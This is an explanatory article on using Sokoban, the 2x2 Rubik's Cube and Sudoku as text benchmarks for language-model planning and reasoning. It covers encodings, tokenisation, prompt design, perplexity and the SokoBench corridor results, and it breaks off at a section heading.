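# Sokoban, the 2x2 Rubik's Cube and Sudoku as text benchmarks for language-model planning and reasoning

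## The three puzzles and why they are used as tests

Sokoban, the 2x2 Rubik's Cube and Sudoku are combinatorial puzzles. Each has a finite number of positions, a few exact rules and a goal that a player either reaches or does not. Researchers write the puzzles as text, ask a language model to solve them, and treat the results as evidence of how well the model plans and reasons. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it produces an answer by predicting one word after another. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different models on the same questions.

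Many recent tests concern reasoning models, which are language models given extra training to write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested both reasoning models and other language models on hard versions of more than 100 types of computer-generated problem. The best reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 63.5%, and the best of the others, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5%. No model reached 50% on games and other tasks that spell out a spatial layout in text. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are now useful mainly for the gap between the two kinds. That gap may not come from the extra training alone, because the models had different makers and differed in other ways too.

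### Sokoban

Sokoban, whose name means "warehouse keeper" in Japanese, is a video game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The player stands in a warehouse seen from above and moves up, down, left or right one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. The puzzle ends when every box is on a target square, and any box can go on any target.

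The small board below comes from *Sokoban Environment*, a documentation page for RAGEN, a toolkit for training and testing language models on multi-turn games. P is the player, X a box, O a target, # a wall and _ an empty floor square.

```
######
#__P_#
#_XO_#
###__#
######
######
```

The box is immediately to the left of the target, so the player has to push it once to the right, from the box's left side. The shortest solution is Left, Left, Down, Right. The two steps left take the player along the top row to the corner of the room, the step down brings the player beside the box, and the step right pushes the box onto the target.

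From the same start, the moves Down, Left lead to a deadlock, a state from which the puzzle can no longer be solved. The step down puts the player on the target square, which is allowed, and the step left pushes the box against the left-hand wall, with another wall below it. The player would have to stand inside the left wall to push the box right, and inside the wall below to push it up. A deadlock can also occur when two boxes come together along a wall, or when a box cuts the player off from squares it needs to reach. The game doesn't signal a deadlock, so the player can keep making legal moves long after the puzzle has become unsolvable.

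This board has ten floor squares, so the player and the box can stand in at most 90 arrangements, and a computer can check them all in an instant. Large levels with many boxes can be much harder. Culberson, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Culberson showed how to convert any computer with a limited memory tape, together with any input to it, into a Sokoban level that has a solution exactly when the computer accepts that input. The player's pushes carry out the computer's steps. Since a computer with little memory can still run for a very long time, a level of modest size can need an enormous number of moves. *PSPACE-Completeness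 of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* gives another proof, which holds even for levels without fixed barriers.

### The 2x2 cube

The 2x2 Rubik's Cube has eight corner pieces with three stickers each, for a total of 24 stickers. It is solved when each of the six faces shows a single colour. Six letters name the faces: U (up), D (down), L (left), R (right), F (front) and B (back). A letter on its own stands for a clockwise quarter turn of that face, as seen when looking straight at it. A prime sign reverses the direction, so R' is a counter-clockwise quarter turn of the right face, and a 2 marks a half turn, as in R2. Reversing both the order of a sequence and the direction of each turn undoes it, so F U' R' undoes R U F'.

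The 2x2 Rubik's Cube has 8! × 3⁷ / 24 = 3,674,160 positions. Its eight corners can be arranged in 8! orders. Seven of them can each have any of three twists, which gives the factor of 3⁷, and their twists determine the twist of the eighth. The cube has no fixed centre pieces to show which way up it is, so the 24 ways of holding it count as one position.

The solution distance of a position is the smallest number of moves that solves it, and it depends on what counts as a move. The greatest distance is 11 if a half turn counts as one move and 14 if it counts as two. According to the puzzle site Virtual Cubes, this result dates to 1981. With half turns counted as one move, 92% of positions are eight, nine or ten moves from solved, and only 2,644 need all 11.

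Every turn of the cube can be undone by the opposite turn, so no move makes the puzzle unsolvable. The cube is difficult because each turn moves four of its eight pieces, so a turn that puts one piece in place often displaces others that were already correct. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that, for the wider family of puzzles in which fixed moves rearrange a set of objects, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a solution exists, but finding the shortest one is PSPACE-complete. But the 2x2 cube has fewer than four million positions, so a program can tabulate the shortest solution to each.

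### Sudoku

A standard Sudoku is a 9x9 grid that a player fills with the digits 1 to 9 so that each row, column and 3x3 block contains every digit once. Some cells, called clues, are filled in from the start. Researchers often use smaller grids. A 4x4 Sudoku has 2x2 blocks and uses the digits 1 to 4. A 6x6 Sudoku, the size in *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025), has 2x3 blocks and uses the digits 1 to 6. *Solving Single-digit Sudoku Subproblems* (2012) also describes a 16x16 form and gives the general rule that blocks of *a* by *b* cells make a grid of *ab* by *ab*.

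A Sudoku conventionally has exactly one solution, which requires at least 17 clues on the 9x9 grid. However, a Sudoku in *RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically graded tasks for training language models, may have several solutions, so the checker tests the completed grid against the rules instead of a stored answer.

Yato and Seta (2003) proved in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* that Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody has found a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Yato and Seta also proved that deciding whether a generalized Sudoku has a second solution is NP-complete even when one solution is known, as it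 is for a designer checking that a puzzle has only one.

These results apply to puzzles whose size can grow without limit. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teaching optimisation through Sudoku, points out that NP-completeness does not directly apply to the 9x9 grid because its size is fixed. The same caution applies to the 2x2 cube and any particular Sokoban board, which are also fixed in size. An ordinary program solves a 9x9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, so a language model's failure on one cannot be explained by the difficulty of the general problem.

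### What makes puzzles attractive to testers

*PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 less familiar puzzles, distinguishes rule-based puzzles such as Sudoku from riddles, which have no definite set of moves and often no clear goal. The rules of a rule-based puzzle fit in a paragraph, so a researcher can put everything the solver needs into the question, and the answer depends little on which facts the model learned in training.

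A program can also generate the puzzles. *RLVE* describes a test environment as three parts: a template for the question, a generator that makes problems at a chosen difficulty level *d*, and a verifier that checks the answer. For the 2x2 cube, the template might hold the rules and a space for the 24 stickers. The generator would start from a solved cube and apply *d* random turns, and the verifier would replay the model's turns and check the final colours. Such a test needs no human grader, and the generator can keep producing new problems.

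Stojanovski and colleagues hold that generation of this kind removes the worry about memorised answers because no two items are identical, but that is too strong for small puzzles. Only 384 positions of the 2x2 cube are one, two or three turns from solved (counting a half turn as one), so a test with shallow scrambles soon repeats itself, and a model may have seen every item before. Long and colleagues chose puzzles with no published strategies because models may already have seen many of the common puzzles in training. Even when a Sudoku grid is new, the rules and standard solving techniques are widely available online.

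Adjustable difficulty lets a researcher find the point at which a model begins to fail. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes all three puzzles in one suite, with a 4x4 Sudoku, and makes Sokoban harder by adding boxes and the cube harder by adding random turns. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) defines difficulty levels for several puzzles, with fewer clues in the harder Sudokus and longer scrambles for the harder cubes. It treats the same level as comparably demanding in every puzzle, which is the designers' judgement. The settings are rough guides even within one puzzle. Ten random turns may leave a cube fewer than ten moves from solved, and a Sokoban level with one awkwardly placed box can be harder than a roomy level with two.

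### From GPT-2 to PlanBench

The practice is older than today's models. For *Puzzle Solving without Search or Human Knowledge*, Noever and Burdick (2021) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on solved mazes, Sudoku grids and full-size 3x3x3 cubes, all written as plain characters. They scrambled the cubes with only one to five random turns and kept 601 of them for the test. GPT-2 solved 14 (2.3%). Only 11 of its answers broke the notation, so it had learned to write lists of turns far better than to choose the right ones. Nine of the 14 correct answers were one to three moves long, and the other five took 52 to 61 moves, though no cube was more than five turns from solved. For Sudoku, the paper shows one grid, which contains errors, and gives no success rate. As models improved, researchers moved from fine-tuning towards putting the puzzle in the prompt,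 sometimes with a few worked examples. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) then applied methods from automated planning, the branch of computer science that writes programs to find sequences of actions. They argued that most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, which could not distinguish planning from recall. They translated formal problems into English from two standard planning domains, Blocksworld (restacking blocks one at a time) and Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane), and checked the answers with a validator, a program that replays a plan step by step. They also supplied obfuscated versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace names such as "block" and "pick up". An ordinary planning program treats the two versions as the same problem, so any drop in a language model's score would suggest that it had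 relied on the familiar words. On 600 Blocksworld problems in plain English, GPT-4 produced a working plan for 206 (34.3%) and an older model, InstructGPT, for 41 (6.8%).

### Three abilities behind a correct answer

Solving these puzzles takes state tracking, search among alternatives, and deduction from constraints, and each puzzle mixes them differently.

State tracking means working out the correct state after each move in a sequence. The cube requires the most state tracking because a single quarter turn moves 12 of the 24 stickers, and, as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* notes for the larger 3x3x3 cube, one wrong update is enough to ruin a whole solution. A step in Sokoban changes only the position of the player and at most one box, but a solution can take many more steps. Sudoku requires little tracking because a correct digit stays in place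 once the player has written it.

Search means trying possible continuations and dropping those that fail. It is central to Sokoban, where the obvious push may lead to a deadlock that becomes apparent only much later. An unfamiliar cube position also requires search, unless the solver knows a ready-made method. Planning means choosing a sequence of moves that leads from the starting state to the goal, and it consists mostly of search and state tracking.

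Deduction from constraints means concluding from the rules that something must or cannot be true. Sudoku relies mainly on this. For example, if a digit can go in only one column of a block, it cannot go in that column outside the block. Many Sudokus can be solved by a chain of such steps. On harder ones, a solver may have to guess a digit and take it back if it leads to a contradiction, which is a form of search. Sokoban also involves deduction. A player who sees that a box in a corner can never move does not need to try pushes that would put it there.

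The number of puzzles a model solves does not show which of these abilities failed, but a separate question sometimes can. Besides asking GPT-4 for plans, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a Blocksworld state and a list of legal actions and asked only for the resulting state, so it did not have to choose any actions. It got 191 of 600 right (31.8%), slightly fewer than when it was asked for plans. Many of its planning failures may therefore have begun with losing track of the blocks.

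## How a puzzle is written as text and put to a model

A puzzle program stores a position as data, for instance as a table with one number for each square. A language model works on text, so the researcher needs an encoding, a fixed way of writing any position as characters. A template adds the rules, the legal moves and the required answer format to complete the prompt. Another program then extracts the moves from the model's reply and applies them to the stored position. The success rate on the same puzzle often changes with the encoding.

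### Encodings

Sokoban usually reaches the model as a character grid, with one character for each square and one line for each row, like the small board in the previous section. That board uses the symbols of *RAGEN* (2025), the paper behind the toolkit it comes from, while *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses @ for the player, $ for a box and a blank space for the floor. A grid also needs symbols for squares that hold two things. *RAGEN* uses S for a player standing on a target, because a plain P would hide the target until the player moved off it. The Sokoban grids in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use abstract symbols so that the model can rely less on meanings it learned in training.

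A list of coordinates gives the positions of the important objects. For the small board, it would put the player at (1,3), the box at (2,2) and the target at (2,3), counting rows and columns from zero and giving the row first. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prints such a list below the grid, which is still needed to show the walls. *CAST* (2026) pairs grid and list in the same way. Coordinate conventions differ between tests and even within one. Chen and colleagues counted from zero in Sokoban and from one in Sudoku. A model that mixes up two conventions can name the wrong square even when its reasoning is otherwise correct.

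The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning programs, names every square and lists all the facts that are true at the start, such as which square the player is on, which square the box is on, and which square is immediately left of another. The ten floor squares of the small board form 13 neighbouring pairs, so listing each pair in both directions takes 26 facts, and placing the player, box and target takes more. The list is far longer than a 36-character grid, but the model no longer has to work out from the layout which squares touch. A researcher can also replace the names with random strings, as in the obfuscated Blocksworld problems. In one experiment, Monti and colleagues had the model read a character grid and write the PDDL facts itself for a planning program to solve.

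A string of 24 colour letters can represent the 2x2 cube, with four letters for each face in turn. In the face order U, D, L, R, F, B, a solved cube might be WWWW YYYY OOOO RRRR GGGG BBBB. The alternative is a net, which shows the six faces as if the cube were unfolded flat. In both forms, at least some of a corner piece's three stickers are far apart in the text, and nothing marks them as parts of the same piece, so the model has to work out which stickers belong together. The same letter can also have several meanings. R can mean the right face, a clockwise turn of that face or the colour red, and B can mean the back face or blue.

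Sudoku fits a character grid well because its cells already contain characters. The following 4x4 puzzle comes from the three-puzzle suite by Wang and colleagues. Brackets mark the clues, which the model may not change, and dots mark the empty cells.

```
[1] .  | [3][2]
[2][3] | [1] .
-------+-------
[4] .  |  .  .
[3][2] | [4] .
```

### Tokens

A program called a tokeniser cuts this text into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the language model an identifying number for each. Common sequences of characters often have their own token, so a row of six wall symbols may arrive as a single number, or as two numbers for chunks of different lengths. The number itself does not show how many symbols it covers, so the model can only have learned that from its training text.

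This makes long walls hard to measure. Monti and colleagues tested models on straight corridors with one box and attribute most failures in long corridors to miscounting. They cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models count common characters more accurately than rare ones such as #.

Tokenisation also makes columns harder to follow. On a board six squares wide, each row takes seven characters, including the line break, so the square directly below another is always seven characters later. If every character were one token, it would also be seven tokens later. When the tokeniser merges some characters and not others, the distance in tokens varies from row to row, and the model has to work out the alignment each time.

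In text, a horizontal corridor is three long rows, while a vertical one is many three-character rows, each ending in a line break. The number of rows gives the vertical corridor's length, so the model has to count near-identical lines instead of identical symbols. Monti and colleagues found their models sensitive to the many line breaks, and they suggest numbering the rows and columns in the text as a possible remedy.

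A researcher who trains a model specifically for the puzzle can avoid this problem by choosing the vocabulary. The mazes in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use a small special vocabulary, with exactly one token for each cell and one for the end of each row. With an existing model, the researcher can only influence the tokens indirectly, for example by putting spaces between the symbols. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) found that using spaces to give each letter of a grid its own token does not always improve accuracy. Removing the spaces, which led the tokeniser to join letters into small groups, improved accuracy on one grid task but made it fall much more steeply on another, a search for words hidden among the letters.

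### Experiments that change only the encoding

The best evidence on encodings comes from mazes, where a researcher can write the same maze in several ways and compare the scores. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same 50 mazes at each size. One version was a character grid. The other was an adjacency list, which names every pair of neighbouring cells with an open path between them, much as PDDL facts do. These are the scores on 5x5 mazes when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

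| Model | Adjacency list | Character grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% |

For three of the four models, the difference between the two encodings is 44 to 52 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 50 mazes. GPT-5-mini shows no real difference. The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, the ranking reversed for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored 8% on the adjacency list and 34% on the grid. All these scores may be somewhat low, because the mazes could contain loops, which can allow more than one valid path, and Li and colleagues accepted only the path they had stored.

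*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) compared four formats on small mazes with only one route to the goal. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate was 34% with a list of the open squares' coordinates, 27% with a description in words, 15% with a character grid and 7% with a picture. The models differed greatly. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70% with coordinates and 30% with the grid, while GPT-4o scored 15% and 14%.

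The mazes were still hard with a readable encoding. Given coordinates, the models could list the open cells of a chosen row with at least 92% accuracy even in the largest mazes, which were 30 cells wide. But their accuracy at counting all the open cells fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 20% in the largest, and no model could find a path through mazes that size.

In both studies the model had to give its path as a list of coordinates. Adjacency lists and coordinate lists already used that notation, but with a character grid the model also had to convert squares into coordinates, which may have caused some of its errors. A Sokoban answer is a list of directions, so coordinates could help less there.

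Character grids are not always a handicap. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models on pictures of mazes, then gave them the correct character grids instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 6% to 80%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%. Models given only the picture typically turned it into a character grid and then searched the grid step by step. These models are newer than the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, and the mazes were different, so it is hard to tell how much of the grid's disadvantage remains for current models.

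No single format suits every model. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes a test that presented the same coordinates as a plain code-like sequence, a set, a dictionary (a list of labelled values) and ordinary prose. The set and the prose worked best in general, but Qwen models did much better with the dictionary. *VAGEN* (2025) trained image-reading models to describe each position in their own words before moving, in Sokoban and four other tasks. Descriptions made of abstract symbols worked worst. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a study of people and models solving mazes together, uses adjacency lists because earlier work had found that they worked much better than grids.

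### The prompts for the three puzzles

A researcher also has to decide how the model should format its reply. All three prompts that Wang and colleagues printed for their suite end with an instruction to put thoughts between "think" tags and moves between "answer" tags, and to write nothing outside them.

The Sokoban prompt introduces a symbol grid and the coordinates of the player, each box and each target. It gives the rules for pushing but does not mention that a box can get permanently stuck. The prompt in *MAGE* (2026) warns the model against pushing boxes into corners or against walls where they cannot move again. This warning leaves the model less planning to do, so scores from the two prompts are not directly comparable.

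The cube prompt gives the goal, the names of the six faces and the 12 quarter turns, but no half turns. It does not explain how the 24 stickers are arranged in the text. The Sudoku prompt gives the rules for a 4x4 grid, explains the brackets and dots, and states that a message after each move will report any conflict. It allows answers in two forms, "place 1 at row 2 col 3" or "1,2,3". If the short form follows the order of the long one, the digit comes first. In the Sudoku prompt used by Chen and colleagues, the digit comes last, so "1,2,3" would mean a 3 in row 1, column 2.

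The Sokoban and cube prompts call for a sequence of moves, and the Sokoban example has three (Right, Right, Up), but Wang and colleagues' settings specify one action per turn, with at most 25 turns. A model that follows the wording literally plans several moves ahead and sends them together, while one that infers the intended format sends a single move and waits for the new board. This could account for some of the difference between two models' scores.

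Each turn also has a length limit, which the printed Sudoku example gives as "150 words (tokens)", although many English words take more than one token. Under either unit, the model has room to justify one digit but little room to search through alternatives. Monti and colleagues allowed their models up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a longer set of prompts in which the model must describe the current position and predict the next one before it answers. The cube version includes a worked example that applies R to a solved cube. The explanation correctly describes the right-hand column of the front face moving to the top, the top's to the back, the back's to the bottom and the bottom's to the front, but the net printed beneath it shows a different result.

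| Face | Before the turn | Correct result of R | Printed net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | white | right column green | right column yellow |
| Front | green | right column yellow | all green |
| Right | red | all red | all white |
| Back | blue | left column white | all blue |
| Down | yellow | right column blue | right column red |

The text under the net says that the front face gains a yellow column, which contradicts the net. The net also has six white stickers and two red ones, although no turn can change the number of stickers of each colour. A model that copied the pattern would learn an impossible move. The error shows how easily a mistake gets into text that no program checks. It does not affect the shorter cube prompt, which has no worked turn.

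### Perplexity and unfamiliar boards

Wang and colleagues call their puzzles "unseen tasks" and support the label with a measurement called perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how low the probabilities were for the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Text that the model predicts well has a low perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7 would have a perplexity of 7, the same as someone guessing evenly among seven options.

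Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban positions, 24.4 on the cube and 15.5 on 4x4 Sudoku. All three are worse than a "random guess" among the symbols a cell can hold, which would give seven, six and five respectively. Perplexity was lower on two tasks written in ordinary language, at 11.7 for a shopping website and 6.0 for a simulated household. Wang and colleagues conclude that the puzzles lie outside what the model learned in training, which they say contradicts the concern that test items were in the training data (contamination).

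The figures suggest that the raw boards are unfamiliar to this model, but the comparison with guessing is weak. Guessing is restricted to seven symbols, whereas the model has to spread its probability over a whole vocabulary. The model's perplexity is also measured per token, while the guessing baseline is per square. If an average token covered three squares, guessing among seven symbols for each square would give a perplexity of 7³ = 343 per token, and the model's 163.9 would be better than chance. For the two language tasks, the baseline is the size of the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, which almost any model would beat. Compared directly, Sudoku's perplexity of 15.5 is not far from the shopping website's 11.7.

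The method comes from Chen and colleagues, who reported the same figures for Sokoban and Sudoku but interpreted them more cautiously, as a rough sign of how familiar the written positions are to the model. Their results also show that perplexity depends heavily on how the same puzzle is written. Adding coordinates to the Sokoban grid lowered it from 163.9 to 19.6, and listing the empty cells of a Sudoku lowered it from 15.5 to 7.3. Part of the fall probably comes from averaging, since the added sentences repeat a fixed wording that is easy to predict. The Sokoban prompt that Wang and colleagues printed already includes coordinates, so 163.9 overstates how unfamiliar the full text was to the models they tested.

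Lower perplexity did not reliably lead to more solutions. Before any training on the puzzles, adding the coordinates slightly lowered the Sokoban scores of three small models and slightly raised that of a fourth. Only the larger GPT-OSS-20B gained clearly, from 45.8% to 55.1%. Once the models trained on the game, the coordinates had larger effects but did not always help. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 52.7% with them and 25.6% without, while Qwen2.5-3B reached 26.2% with them and 31.4% without. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Training stalled when they kept the wording of the added text but filled in random coordinates, so the content of that text did matter.

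Perplexity cannot rule out contamination either. It was measured on one small model, and other models learned from other data. A model may also have been trained on the same puzzle in a different notation, or have learned a method for solving it without having seen this style of board. Perplexity also doesn't rank the puzzles by difficulty. The model Wang and colleagues used to measure it solved none of the Sudokus, which had the lowest perplexity of the three puzzles, and 11% of the one-box Sokoban levels, which had the highest.

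### Whole solutions and turn-by-turn play

In whole-solution prompting, the model must give the complete list of moves, or the complete grid, in one reply. Monti and colleagues tested Sokoban this way, giving the model the board, a key to the symbols and one solved example. In turn-by-turn play, the model sends one or a few moves, a program applies them, and the model receives the new position.

An example in RAGEN's documentation shows the difference on the small board from the previous section. The model first replies Left, Down, Up. The move left works, but the other two do nothing, because Down would push the box into a wall and Up would move the player into one. The model then receives the new board, replies Left, Down, Right, and solves the puzzle. Under whole-solution prompting, it would have failed because it would have had only its first reply.

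Whole-solution prompting therefore tests planning and state tracking together. The model has to track every intermediate position without being shown any of them, so a failure may mean that it chose a bad plan or that it lost track of the position while carrying out a good one. In turn-by-turn play the program tracks the position, so the score depends more on whether the model can choose a good next move from a correct position, and also on whether it can use what it is shown after a mistake.

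In turn-by-turn play, how easily a model can recover from a mistake depends on the puzzle. It can undo a wrong turn of the cube with one more move, but a Sokoban deadlock is permanent. *CAST* ends the game as soon as its program detects a deadlock, whereas other setups may let the model keep moving until its turns run out.

A Sudoku player who is told about conflicts can skip much of the deduction. The 4x4 puzzle shown earlier has six empty cells and a limit of 20 actions. Suppose a player goes through the cells from left to right and top to bottom, tries 1, 2, 3 and 4 in each, and moves on as soon as the program reports no conflict. The six cells take four, four, one, two, three and one tries, so the player finishes in 15 actions without reasoning about the puzzle. A correct grid in a single reply, with no conflict messages, would be better evidence that a model had worked out the digits.

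The number of moves allowed in each reply also matters. *RAGEN* lets a model send up to ten, and the small board needs only four. The Sokoban levels in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* all have solutions of at most eight moves. When solutions are this short, allowing ten moves per reply turns the game into whole-solution prompting with several attempts. With one move per reply, as in Wang and colleagues' settings, the model sees the board after every move and needs to work out later positions itself only if it chooses to look ahead.

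## Keeping track of the board over many moves

In whole-solution prompting, a model can choose its tenth move well only if it has correctly tracked the player and boxes through the first nine. Each state depends on the one before it, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

On the small board from the first section, the player starts at (1,3) and the solution is Left, Left, Down, Right. Suppose a model mistakenly places the player at (1,1) after one Left. Its next two updates follow the rules from that position, with Down leading to (2,1) and Right pushing the box onto the target, so it answers Left, Down, Right. On the real board, the first move leaves the player at (1,2), directly above the box. Down does nothing because the box has a wall beneath it, and Right returns the player to the starting square, so the box never moves.

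If a model makes a mistake in tracking the cube, tracking later turns correctly won't fix it. Every turn is reversible, so two different positions stay different when the same turns are applied to both. A model with the wrong stickers after turn 3 will still have wrong stickers after turn 30, unless a later mistake happens to cancel the first. In Sokoban, walls can sometimes correct an error, because a player who moves into a wall stays in place. Suppose the model places the player one square too close to a wall. If the plan then includes enough moves toward the wall for the real player to reach it, the model's position will match the real one again.

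### One box in a corridor

Monti and colleagues published *SokoBench* in January 2026 to test long solutions with nearly everything else that makes Sokoban hard taken out. Each level is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box between them. In the symbols used earlier, a corridor of five squares might look like this:

```
#######
#P_X_O#
#######
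```

The solution is Right, Right, Right. The first move puts the player next to the box, and the other two push the box onto the target. The player always finishes on the square next to the target, so a corridor of L squares with the player at one end and the target at the other takes L − 2 moves, wherever the box starts.

The corridors run from 5 to 100 squares in steps of five, each in four orientations, for a total of 80 levels. Rotating the corridors makes it less likely that a level appeared in a model's training data, and it also shows whether direction matters. Monti and colleagues ran each level eight times, which gave 32 answers per model at each length and 640 per model in all. They tested three reasoning models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B. The two OpenAI models ran at their default "medium" reasoning effort, and each reply was limited to 32,768 tokens.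 An answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored list of moves exactly.

Accuracy was fairly high in short corridors, declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and eventually fell to zero, at a length that differed between models. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with a peak in accuracy around length 50. Monti and colleagues suspect that it had memorised something relevant, but they could not check this. Each length has only four levels and 32 answers, so a rise of about ten percentage points could also be due to chance.

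The models wrote more as the corridors grew. The table gives the average number of extra tokens for each additional square:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.8 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 39.4 | 85.9 |

These are loose fits, especially for wrong answers, whose lengths varied widely. The trend for correct answers holds only for corridors shorter than 50, because the models solved too few of the longer ones. Still, output kept growing with difficulty, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models began to write less once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty.

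The models often hit the token limit in the longer corridors. Monti and colleagues read the models' working and found that the main cause was looping, in which a model repeated the same move or piece of reasoning until it reached the limit. The limit was not especially tight, since going from 5 squares to 100 at 86 tokens per square adds about 8,200 tokens, a quarter of the allowance. A higher limit would probably only have let the looping models repeat themselves for longer.

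The correct answer to every level is one direction repeated, so the model only has to know how many times to write it. *SokoBench* therefore largely tests counting, both of the squares in the text and of the moves already written, which fits Monti and colleagues' diagnosis of miscounting. Some plans end with the player on the target square, where the box should be. Monti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model lost track of the game's rules rather than miscounted. But they calculate the final position by adding up the moves without checking for obstacles, so a plan with one move too many would give the same result.

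Monti and colleagues treat the corridors mainly as a sanity check. The levels have no deadlocks and no choice of route, so a perfect score would not show that a model can plan. The failures also may not carry over to ordinary Sokoban, where a straight run of 50 identical squares is rare.

Monti and colleagues changed their explanation of the results between versions of the paper. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the fall after 25 moves suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the journal version, they attribute the same fall to errors that build up, with no chance of recovery, as the model writes its answer in a single pass. The new abstract also refers to character counting and long but simple state tracking instead of "inherent architectural limitations". This wording fits the experiment better, since a corridor needs almost no forward planning. The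 claim that errors have no chance of recovery is still too strong for reasoning models, which can count again before they answer.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that a model has the same probability p of making a mistake at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The probability of getting through L steps is then

success = (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.01, this is 0.99²⁵ = 0.78 for 25 moves and 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 for 100. Monti and colleagues suggest that this formula may explain their results, since occasional slips would be tolerable in short corridors but not in long ones. The first two rows below show its predictions. The third is an invented comparison in which the error rate starts at 0.06% and rises by 0.06 percentage points with every move, reaching 6% at move 100.

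| Error rate per move | 5 moves | 25 moves | 50 moves | 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Constant 3% | 86% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| Rising from 0.06% to 6% | 99% | 82% | 46% | 5% |

A constant error rate poorly fits a plateau followed by a collapse. Under the formula, success at 100 moves is success at 25 moves raised to the fourth power. A model that solved 95% of the 25-move corridors would solve 81% of the 100-move ones, and a model that solved 5% at 100 moves would have solved only 47% at 25. The curve drops fastest at the start, then flattens out, and never rises, so it cannot produce GPT-5-mini's peak at 50 moves. An error rate that grows as the moves accumulate fits the reported results much better.

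The model may estimate the length of the wall from a few tokens and then write roughly that many moves, rather than work in separate steps. The estimate would usually be exact for short walls and slightly off for long ones, so accuracy would also plateau and then fall. In that case, an "error rate per move" would not describe anything the model does.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, offer another explanation for plateaus, based on search. They call a search systematic if it obeys the rules of the puzzle, reaches a goal, and includes only steps that help to find a goal or rule out an alternative. They argue that reasoning models instead wander, skipping branches, returning to positions they have already examined, backtracking to the wrong place, or continuing to use a state that an earlier move has changed. In one run of the 24 Game, where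 the player combines four numbers to make 24, a model was given 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be solved as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). The model repeated the same loop 90 times and used up its token budget.

To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items that included duplicates. The models ranged from small versions of DeepSeek R1 to OpenAI's o3. Every model found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner.

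Their formula describes a search through a tree of two-way choices. If the tree is d levels deep and has m solutions, and the model has a probability q of not skipping a branch at each choice, then

success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and a single solution, success is 66% at depth 5, 39% at depth 10 and 14% at depth 20. With ten solutions, it is above 99% at depths 5 and 10, 77% at depth 20 and 15% at depth 40. A search that misses some moves can therefore look nearly flawless on shallow problems with many solutions. The formula exaggerates this somewhat because it treats the ten solutions as independent. Solutions in a real tree share branches, so one early omission can lose several of them.

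Monti and colleagues describe the looping in their corridors as wandering of this kind. The comparison is loose, because a corridor has no side branches to explore. A model that loops there is probably redoing its own count. The formula doesn't help explain the plateau either, since each corridor has only one correct answer, and with m = 1 the formula reduces to steady exponential decay. Wandering is more relevant to Sokoban levels with several boxes, which have many possible routes.

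### What a transformer can track in one pass

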